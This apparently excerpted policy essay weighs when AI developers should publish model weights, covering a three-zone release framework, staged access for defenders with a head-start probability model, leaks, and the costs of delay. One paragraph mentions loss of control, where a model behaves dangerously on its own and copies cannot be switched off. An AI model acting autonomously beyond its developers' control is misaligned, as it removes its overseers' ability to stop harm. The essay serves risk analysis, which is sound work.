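Developers need assurance before they publish weights that attackers could modify to get serious help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. They also need it before sharing such weights with a large group of approved researchers, because one leak has the same effect as publication. The assessment has to consider the most dangerous model that someone could make from the weights.

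A hosted model also needs assurance before release if a few answers could enable a catastrophe. The developer can rely partly on classifiers, but has to show that they work before any customer gets access.

Tse and colleagues sort open-weight releases into three zones. Green models are acceptable to publish even if others modify them, yellow models call for restricted or staged release, and red models should stay unpublished while the developer reassesses them. Identity checks and filters cannot protect published weights, so the main safeguard for yellow models is the choice of how to release them. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, gives its own GLM-5.3 as an example. The company says it first let approved security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

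The framework's recommendation of lighter evaluation for models well below the best closed ones is less convincing, because such models can still be dangerous in absolute terms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of risk before they consider marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* notes that government bodies recognize restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

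Limited access can substitute for some assurance when harm grows with the number of users or how long they have access. This is true of much expert biology, the search for software flaws, and distillation. Ordinary faults in hosted models, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, need even less assurance before release. A developer should still test for them, but can rely more on quick detection and rollback.

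Giving defenders a model first works only if they act in time. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders take six months on average, so μ is 2 a year. Commey's baseline for attackers is 0.95 a year, or about 13 months on average. A six-month head start then succeeds about 52% of the time, and a year raises this only to 64%. Speeding up defenders can therefore help more than extending the restriction. The attackers' rate is an assumption, so the percentages are only illustrative.

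Testing a model does not address every irreversible risk, so outsiders also need to examine the company's practices. A model that passes all its tests can still leak, as LLaMA did, or go online before approval, as WizardLM-2 did. Preventing this requires good security and a reliable release procedure. Tests of a model's answers also reveal little about what another company could learn by training on millions of them. No test prevents imitation after an announcement, because imitation depends on what the developer discloses.

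Loss of control is harder to classify. Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about the evidence, but a developer can at least try to switch off a hosted model that behaves dangerously on its own. It cannot do this for copies on other people's machines, so it has reason to test for such behaviour before publishing the weights.

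### The people whom waiting harms

Waiting also harms people. In the example, the model is safe nine times out of ten, and in each of those cases a year of testing loses 10 units of benefit without preventing any harm. The lost benefit might include better treatment for patients, or the chance for small companies to repair a flaw before criminals find it. The people affected are hard to identify, so a developer or government can easily overlook them.

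Withholding a release can also cause permanent losses. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where money spent on controlling emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs during a delay may be irreversible too. Calling a release irreversible is therefore not enough to justify withholding it.

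A developer that delays a release can still publish the model later, but one that has published a dangerous model cannot end the harm it causes. This difference matters a great deal when the possible harm is catastrophic, but when the possible harm is modest, the people who lose from waiting may well have the stronger claim.

Restrictions can also delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Commey argues that well-funded attackers may steal a model, distil it or use a foreign equivalent, while defenders with little money have to wait. At the paper's baseline rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, compared with 50% for a defender. Immediate release would therefore help defenders more often than it would help sophisticated attackers, but it would also reach opportunistic criminals, who are the least likely to find a substitute on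 their own. Each of the four policies in Commey's model, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, is best under some assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that release is generally better.

The two-period example is similarly sensitive. If the benefit were 11 units a year instead of 10, releasing now without rollback would be worth 10 and running a perfect test first would be worth 9.9, so the developer should release now. People who agree about the danger may therefore still disagree about whether to wait, because they estimate the benefits differently.

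The best answer to this objection is to shorten the wait. If testing takes one month instead of a year, a safe model is available for 23 of the 24 months, and a perfect test is worth 17.25 units. That is more than the 8 units from an immediate release without rollback. It is also more than the 13 units from a release with rollback, because the example lets a dangerous model run for a year before anyone withdraws it.

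A short test can be worth running even if it misses most dangerous models. With a one-month delay, testing first is better than an irreversible release if it catches more than about 3.5% of dangerous models, compared with 80% for a one-year delay. Developers can shorten the delay by preparing tests while the model is still in training and giving outside evaluators early access. If the model is safe enough to host, they can also offer it through their own service while they decide whether to release the weights, so that many of the people who need it do not have to wait.
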